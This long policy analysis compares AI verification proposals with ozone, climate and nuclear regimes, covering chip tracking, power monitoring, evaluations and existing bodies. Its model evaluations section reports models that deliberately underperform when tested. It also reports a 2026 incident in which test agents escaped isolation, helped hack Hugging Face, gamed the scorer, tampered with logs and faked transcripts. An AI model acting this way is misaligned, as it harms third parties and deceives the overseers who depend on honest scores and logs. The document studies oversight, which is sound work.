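| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
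| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Members had adjusted the Montreal Protocol seven times by 2018. Developing countries had more time to comply, and a fund paid for much of their conversion to other chemicals. The United Nations (2018) expected the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of the century.

The voting rule deals well with the conflict between vetoes and speed. In 1987 the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, so the largest consumers could together block a change. The London Amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this test with separate majorities of rich and poor countries. No single country has a veto, but either group can block a change. The United States and China would probably demand stronger protection in an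 AI treaty, and each might insist on a veto.

Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment can only change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1997 meeting. The adjustments took effect in June 1998, six months after the United Nations notified members, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect in November 1999. An AI treaty that listed dangerous abilities by name would often need amending, since the next dangerous ability might not be on the list.

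The procedure is fast for a treaty but slow for AI. Members adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). With the six months' notice before the meeting, that makes about 14 months from proposal to binding rule. The United Nations panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend continued, the length would grow during a delay by a factor of:

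2^(t/d)

Here t is the delay and d is the doubling time, both in months. Over a 14-month delay, task length grows by a factor of 4 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every four. Task length is a rough measure of ability and does not measure danger, but the calculation shows how far a limit could fall behind even if members followed the procedure exactly. Members could shorten the notice periods, but some governments would then have to vote before their own experts had studied the proposal.

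The ozone limits are set in tonnes of a named gas, which factories and customs officers can measure. AI has no equally good unit, and limits set in compute become outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. Members could adjust the limits every year and still fail to control the danger if the unit is a poor measure of it.

### A standing scientific panel

The IPCC was the model for much of the discussion about an AI panel. Two UN agencies set it up in 1988, and it has since completed six assessments, one every five to seven years. Its authors, who are usually unpaid, review published studies rather than do new research, and they publish drafts for other experts and governments to criticise. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 comments.

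Government delegates from the member countries then meet the report's authors, often for a week or more, and must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept without editing. The main benefit of this slow process is that a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss its findings in later negotiations.

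The first assessment appeared in 1990 and helped start the talks that produced the climate convention two years later. In 1995 the delegates accepted that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate, over the objections of some oil-exporting states. But approval also lets governments remove unwelcome material. In 2014 they took figures that grouped countries' emissions by income out of a summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. Through 2025 they could not agree on a timetable for the main volumes of the seventh assessment.

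The IPCC's record suggests that a panel can settle disputes about facts more easily than disputes about who should pay. Its schedule would be far too slow for AI. While an AI panel spent five years on a report, the length of tasks that models could complete would grow more than 300-fold, even at the slower of the two rates.

### The two scientific reports on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members come from every region, and two are American and two are Chinese. They serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations (2026) describes them as independent of any government, company or institution.

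The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one in 2027. It can issue short briefs on urgent subjects at any time. The members fully controlled the content, so governments did not approve the text line by line. This made the panel much faster than the IPCC, but it means that no government has committed itself to the findings. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. The Assembly also restricted it to non-military matters, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. These are among the subjects on which rival governments most need shared facts.

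The United Nations panel reports several gaps in AI testing that would make inspection harder. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests. Others can recognise when they are being tested and may perform worse on purpose, so a low score on a test for a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Methods for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are still underdeveloped.

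The panel knows little more about the remedies than about the risks. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company commitments, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Governments are therefore uncertain about both the harm a rule should prevent and whether the rule would help.

The other main assessment, which is older, is a series of reports that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second full report appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to this report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). An advisory panel included people nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but the experts decided what to write. They made no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian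 Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page.

Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", a framing the UN panel adopted. Governments that act early may choose rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence, it may come too late to prevent harm.

The two reports agree closely, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report for its warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Both groups also draw on much of the same published research. Unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, AI scientists need a developer's permission to study the inside of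 a closed model, so a panel that may read only what developers publish will keep finding the same gaps.

### Monitoring before the treaty takes effect

The nuclear test ban shows that governments can start collecting evidence before they have a binding treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

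The countries that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a commission in Vienna to prepare for it, and the commission has built most of the monitoring network even though the treaty is not yet in force. The network is planned to have 337 stations and laboratories around the world, of which about 300 are working. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts look for signs of an explosion, and every signatory can see the data.

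In October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network was only partly complete and the explosion was small, but more than 20 stations detected it. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that were consistent with a release from North Korea. The network has detected all six North Korean tests. Governments also use its data for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to keep paying for it even though the treaty has not entered into force.

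Preparation began 20 years before the treaty, in 1976, when a group of government scientists started meeting in Geneva to work out how countries could exchange earthquake data. The group ran three international trials before or during the negotiations, so diplomats could write the treaty around equipment that scientists had already tested.

The commission can monitor for tests before the treaty takes effect, but it may not send inspectors to a suspected test site until then. American officials have accused Russia and China of secret tests too small for the network to identify, and nobody has the right to visit the sites and settle the question.

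The ozone treaty has a similar history. It has no international inspectors, but in 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again. In both cases the evidence crossed borders in the air or the ground, so scientists could collect it without entering the country responsible. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, so early monitoring of AI would depend much more on the cooperation of governments and companies.

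### Guidance first or access first?

People who want guidance to come first argue that inspectors need an agreed threshold for danger. Nuclear inspectors use the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. Without such a threshold, an AI inspector would have to examine everything or choose arbitrarily. Donald Mahley made the same objection to inspecting biological laboratories.

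A threshold chosen too early could also last too long. The IAEA has used much the same significant quantities since the 1970s, although critics have long argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with less. Governments are reluctant to renegotiate a number once they have agreed on it and hired inspectors to apply it. A bad first agreement might also make companies and governments less willing to try a second. On this view, an AI body should spend its first years agreeing on terms, comparing tests and training officials, and should ask for inspectors once it has worked out what they need to check.

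The opposing argument is that governments may not have time to learn from accidents. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and governments wrote their conventions on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. This approach is tolerable when each accident is limited and leaves time to prevent the next, but it fails if the first serious accident spreads too quickly to stop or causes irreversible damage. Bengio said at the launch of the UN report that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (United Nations), and Guterres's advice to governments was "Do not wait" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

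Supporters of early access also argue that inspection can produce the missing knowledge. The Cold War provides a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought its estimates of the Soviet explosions were too high. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a smaller Soviet bomb could produce the same vibrations.

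Neither side could settle this from its own territory, so in 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The results helped both countries calibrate their methods. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they had signed it.

This case partly supports early access. The two governments had already agreed on the limit and used the visits to learn how to measure it. Governments have not yet decided what the limit for AI should be. Access might still help them decide, because outside scientists could compare models from several developers under the same conditions, which the UN panel cannot do with published data. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

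Supporters and opponents of early inspection can both appeal to what economists call option value, the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision. Nobody can recall the copies once a dangerous model's weights are released, so there is a case for checking the model first. Creating an inspection body is also hard to undo, as is the loss of any secret its inspectors leak. But governments can close an agency or let its mandate expire, while they may have no way to reverse a catastrophe. This difference favours giving inspectors early access if governments think a catastrophe is reasonably likely, but they disagree about that probability.

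Governments could narrow the dispute by deciding on access separately from limits. Supporters of guidance are right that nobody can find a breach of a rule that does not exist, but waiting will not produce evidence that only developers hold, as their opponents rightly argue. Governments could first give an international body the right to test models and examine safety records until a set date, under strict secrecy rules. The body could report what it learned without accusing anyone. Governments could add limits later through a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's. The test-ban network and the 1988 visits both produced evidence before the treaties they served were in force.

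Starting inspections before agreeing on limits still has two weaknesses. Companies and governments may refuse to open their laboratories to inspectors who cannot yet say what they are looking for, and the states with the most to hide could use that uncertainty as an excuse. The inspection body might also discover an urgent danger before its members had agreed on any limit. It could warn them, but they would have to improvise a response. Even with long-established rules, the IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to send its June 2025 finding against Iran to the Security Council.

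## What in AI could an inspector check?

Nuclear inspectors can uncover a hidden programme from a few particles of uranium on a cotton cloth. Writing for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI offers inspectors nothing comparable. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which are hard to produce and leave measurable traces. AI is essentially software, with uses throughout society, and anyone can download some models for free. Afina and Lewis conclude that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain and that checks like the IAEA's would not work.

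Finished models are hard to inspect because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, and an inspector who had counted one copy would know nothing about the others. The training of frontier models should be easier to inspect, because it still takes large stocks of chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. According to *Trends in AI*, updated by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold, so the largest training runs seem to need a rising share of the world's new hardware.

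The chips also come from very few suppliers, which makes them more like enriched uranium than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

An inspector learns less from finding a chip than from finding plutonium. The same chip can be used to train a dangerous model, answer a customer's questions or run a climate simulation, and it looks the same from outside in each case. Inspectors would have to establish how the chips were being used as well as where they were.

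### Borrowing from the nuclear toolkit

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state. She considered how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to run it and how soon it could start.

She rates a public database of AI developments as highly feasible. The IAEA's database of public information updates twice a day, and researchers could build a similar one for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium, because they already publish reports on their new models but choose what to put in them. She rates a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low, because no international body has the power to demand one.

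Krawec rates how easily each tool could be introduced, not how much it would reveal. A database of public information is unlikely to expose a secret data centre. The inventory is the closest of the three to a nuclear material account, and she finds that the main obstacle to it is political.

| What inspectors would check | What the state or company would declare | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|---|
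| Chips | Type, number and location | Compare with makers' and sellers' records, count a sample |
| Data centres | Address, size and power supply | Visits, satellite images, electricity data |
| Training runs | Code, data, chips used and total compute | Power and network monitoring, re-running a sample |
| Model evaluations | Test methods and results | Repeat the tests, add unannounced ones |
| Safety procedures | Rules, records and incidents | Interviews, document audits, investigations |
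| Research | Projects and experiments | Code review, interviews, whistleblowers |

### Chips

New chips are the easiest to account for. Inspectors could record each one at the factory, follow it through packaging and shipping, and confirm its arrival at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because so few factories can make advanced chips, and any factory a state built in secret would have to be huge and complex.

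Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

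The standard unit for comparing AI chips is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and the standard measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of that amount. If the million missing chips were as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for 50 runs of 10^27 FLOP at once.

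An inventory would also miss older chips and consumer graphics cards if the agreement did not cover them.

### Data centres

Inspectors can find the largest data centres without the host's help. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers that look unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every known data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

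Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, would leave unregistered. Each cluster, including cooling, uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. That is too much to hide in an ordinary home, and the steady load would stand out at most businesses, which use less power at night. Utilities already look for similar patterns. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as one of these clusters. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the grid with the power that customers' meters recorded.

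A cluster is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory or office that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips in this way, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample. They could set the sample size with the formula that nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium, n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)), where n is the number of sites to visit, N is the number of possible hosts, d is the number of hidden clusters and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them.

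A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need about 131 clusters. With β = 0.05, n comes to about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, which agrees with Parshall's own result:

| Size of the hidden run | Clusters of 16 chips needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage even the largest of these figures. A bigger project is easier to catch because it has to be hidden in more places, and inspectors need to find only one of them.

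These estimates assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips, that the site takes its power from the grid, and that nobody has falsified the electricity data. The last assumption is reasonable for a government looking for criminals in its own country. It fails for an international body if the government supplying the data is also hiding the chips.

### How a fixed limit ages

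Smaller runs are harder to find, and every year developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start.

Estimates of g, the rate of algorithmic progress, vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes estimates of about 3× and about 4× a year, the higher one a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a very uncertain estimate of several times a year, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, but its 60× is an average that depends on the analyst's own weights, and the median in the same data is about 16×.

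Suppose governments set a limit of 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to train an equally dangerous model later.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
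| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At Amodei's rate, a developer could match the dangerous model with a quarter of the permitted compute after one year and a sixteenth after two, without hiding anything. After two years, a developer using all the permitted compute could train a model that would have needed 16 times as much when governments set the limit.

The hardware needed would shrink just as much. By Parshall's figures, a two-year run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 200 H100s. If the compute needed fell 16-fold, about 12 would be enough, provided they had the memory to hold the model. That is fewer than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

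A fixed limit would still catch the biggest developers, because their training runs keep growing. It would miss the many others who could reach the same level of danger with less compute a year or two later. Governments could keep lowering the limit, as members of the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites. In Parshall's table, reducing the size of the hidden run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP requires nine times as many inspections.

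### Training runs

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. The operator would declare each large training run and the compute it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the compute threshold in European Union law depends on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government can independently check them. Cloud companies keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Inspectors could use these now, but the records do not cover companies that use their own chips.

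**Power monitoring.** A chip draws power in different patterns during training and inference (running a finished model for its users). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on these recordings could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector developed using the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the hardest. An additional test raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

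This method's weakness is that the program learns only from disguises inspectors have thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested a monitor that records the work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the operator secretly runs training while inspectors are making the reference recording, the monitor can learn to accept it and then give no warning.

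One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on only one false alarm, but the calculation shows that monitoring every chip would require a much lower rate.

A single meter for the whole building would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the roughly once-a-second rise and fall in power as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute periods with no training, which would mean about three false alarms a day. With a full day of data and a much stricter alarm threshold, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tested.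 In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. All the power data were simulated, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

**How much compute?** Power data are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on how the operator runs the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the most that an operator could hide. In simplified form:

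hidden work ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × D + S) / r_hidden

D is the declared work. A declared operation could use between r_low and r_high in energy, and a hidden one could use as little as r_hidden. S is the uncertainty about how much energy goes to cooling and other overheads.

Suppose the operator declares 100 units of work, each of which could take between 6 and 10 joules, and a hidden unit takes at least 5. Ignoring overheads, the operator could do the declared work at 6 joules a unit, let inspectors believe it took 10, and use the other 400 joules for up to 80 hidden units, if the chips had time to spare. If inspectors re-ran the declared work and found that it took between 9 and 10 joules a unit, the operator could hide at most 20 units.

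Kimpson and colleagues found that, on real chips, a power meter alone could not in the worst case rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic. With extra declarations and the right to re-run work, it fell to 5.9%. Inspectors can therefore use a meter to spot undeclared training, but they cannot use it to enforce a limit measured in FLOP unless they also have access to the work itself.

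**Re-running the work.** Inspectors could check a declared job by re-running it, but they need to know that the operator has given them the real inputs and outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world. It would send inspectors a fingerprint of all the data that passed, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors could not read the data from the code, which would help protect the operator's secrets. Later they could pick fingerprints at random and ask the operator to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check.

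If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much data the site handles. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has tested the design. The design would fail if the operator had another way to get data out of the building, and small variations in a model's answers could still carry hidden information.

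Those variations also make it hard to tell a false record from an honest one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know certain settings. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that a server ran the claimed model, and reduces the time needed from minutes to milliseconds. Both methods check inference, but a treaty that limits the creation of dangerous models would depend more on checking training, which takes far more computing to repeat.

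**Meters inside the chip.** A tamper-resistant counter in each chip would be the most direct way to check a compute limit. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's software. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use and found that those a treaty would need most, including secure meters, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

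### Model evaluations

Inspectors could also test the finished model. The developer would declare its own test results, and inspectors would repeat those tests and add others. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release by agreement with their developers, so inspections of this kind could begin sooner than most hardware checks.

But a test result is weaker evidence than a material account. Eight kilograms of plutonium weigh the same whoever measures them, and inspectors know roughly how large their measurement error is. A model may do much better on the same test when someone gives it better instructions, more tools or a little extra training, so a low score may only mean that inspectors tested it badly.

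Nuclear inspectors also know from a plant's records how much material they should find, but AI evaluators have no comparable figure. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers treating unexpected gains in ability as a sign of undeclared work, but finds that researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a model a given amount of compute and data will produce. He concludes that test scores can justify a closer look but cannot prove a breach.

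Unlike uranium, an AI model may also react to being inspected. The UN's scientific panel reported that some models can recognise a test. An incident in July 2026 showed how far AI agents may go to influence a test. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in separate, closed environments on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

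METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

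An inspector who saw only the final scores could have overestimated the agents' skill at the set tasks, and would not have learned that the agents could organise an attack on a real company. The false transcripts are an even bigger problem, because inspectors would normally use them to check a doubtful score. Inspectors would need logs that the agents could not alter, just as the IAEA needs cameras and seals that a plant's operator cannot open unnoticed.

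Even a perfect test would need a pass mark, and governments have not agreed on one. They might decide that a model is too dangerous if it breaks into a well-defended network once in a hundred attempts, or only if it succeeds half the time. They would also have to decide how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide, and whether to compare the model with an expert or a beginner. Until they settle this, two inspectors could get identical results and disagree about whether the developer had broken the rules.

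### Safety procedures

A company could declare how it secures its model weights, who can stop a release and what it does after an accident. Auditors would then read its records and interview its staff, as ICAO's auditors do at an aviation authority. Inspectors could also stay on site. Scher points out that the US nuclear regulator has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

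METR's investigation is a small example of what outsiders can learn in this way. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their visit improved on the company's account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported that the agents did so to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

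OpenAI agreed to the visit and could remove material from the report. The investigators wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the company's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access as American air-crash investigators. METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

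An auditor can confirm that a procedure exists without noticing that it does not work. OpenAI, for example, had put its agents in separate environments, so an auditor with a checklist might have recorded them as isolated. Companies also set different safety rules for themselves, so auditors would need a common minimum standard before they could say that a company had fallen short.

### Research

Controls on chips and training runs would lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing power. Some proposals would therefore restrict the research itself, and Scher lists 28 ways to help check that states complied. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that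 could reliably find every cluster of that size.

People may be easier to monitor than machines. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect and pay those who report secret projects. Insiders can expose such projects, as defectors did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could start a similar scheme for AI quickly.

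Inspectors at declared laboratories could have AI search the code for banned methods and report only possible breaches to them, so that they would see few of the company's secrets. They could also check large training runs for unfamiliar techniques. A secret group might invent a method on a few chips, but it would probably need a large data centre to prove that it worked at full scale.

The checks on people will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because an AI researcher can run on hidden chips and will not report the organization running it. Scher also warns that governments could use their powers to monitor scientists to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. And governments would have to define the banned research, which is harder than listing banned chemicals because the same discovery could make a medical model cheaper and a dangerous one possible.

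### What inspectors could do first

Inspectors could start now by checking the largest data centres, the supply of new chips and billing records, investigating incidents, and conducting interviews. These checks need cooperation or legal powers more than new technology. They would cover most of the companies that can train frontier models today, but would give little assurance that a determined government had no hidden site.

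Power monitoring in working data centres, traffic fingerprints, re-running training and secure meters inside chips all need more research. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Several papers had begun to address this by November, so some of these methods may be ready sooner than they seemed in April. Secure meters will take longest. If chipmakers began work at the end of 2026, enough meters would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to Ansari's timetable. By mid-2032, the compute needed for a given ability would be about 2,000 times lower than at the end of 2026 if it kept falling fourfold a year.

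Inspectors could gather evidence now on evaluations, compute limits, safety procedures and research bans, but they could not declare a breach until governments agreed on a standard. Governments are far from agreeing even on the simplest number, the limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to check them. Only four named a limit above which training would be illegal, and these ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

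## What has been built or proposed for AI, and how would each design handle a breach?

As of December 2026, no worldwide body has a right to inspect an AI developer. EU law lets the European Commission examine models that companies offer in the EU. Elsewhere, outsiders depend on national authorities or on the developer's consent.

### What exists in December 2026

| Arrangement | How binding is it? | Who checks? |
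|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion only | Nobody |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) | Shared methods, no duties | National institutes, mostly by agreement with developers |
| ISO/IEC standards | Voluntary | Private auditors whom the company hires |
| OECD principles and reporting framework | Voluntary | Companies report on themselves |
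| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding on states that ratify it | States report to one another |
| US–China incident channel | Political agreement | Each government decides what to report |
| Paris Declaration | Political commitment | National authorities and independent evaluators |

The Global Dialogue has the widest membership and the least power. All 193 UN members met companies and researchers in Geneva in July 2026, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly has not authorised any session after that. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, most groups ranked safety first, but governments gave top priority to building their own skills and infrastructure. Since its members mainly want help, the Dialogue is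 unlikely to begin by asking for inspectors.

NAAIMES connects the national institutes that test AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, several members tested the same Meta model to see how far their methods agreed. The network itself has no access to models, so each institute relies on its national law or on developers to get it. The American institute has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding which models the scheme covers.

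The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards that companies may adopt. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. A company can pay a private auditor to certify that it complies. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities, so a company could build a dangerous model and keep its certificate.

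The OECD has had principles on AI since 2019. It also runs a reporting framework for the G7, in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. Governments updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted a month later.

The only binding treaty in the table is the convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Britain, the United States and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when it or its companies use AI, and must report to a conference of the members within two years. The convention exempts national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use, so it would hardly apply to a company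 secretly training a model.

The European Union's AI Act grants powers much closer to those of an inspection body. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its authority comes from controlling access to a large market, so a company outside Europe that keeps a model for its own use is largely beyond its reach.

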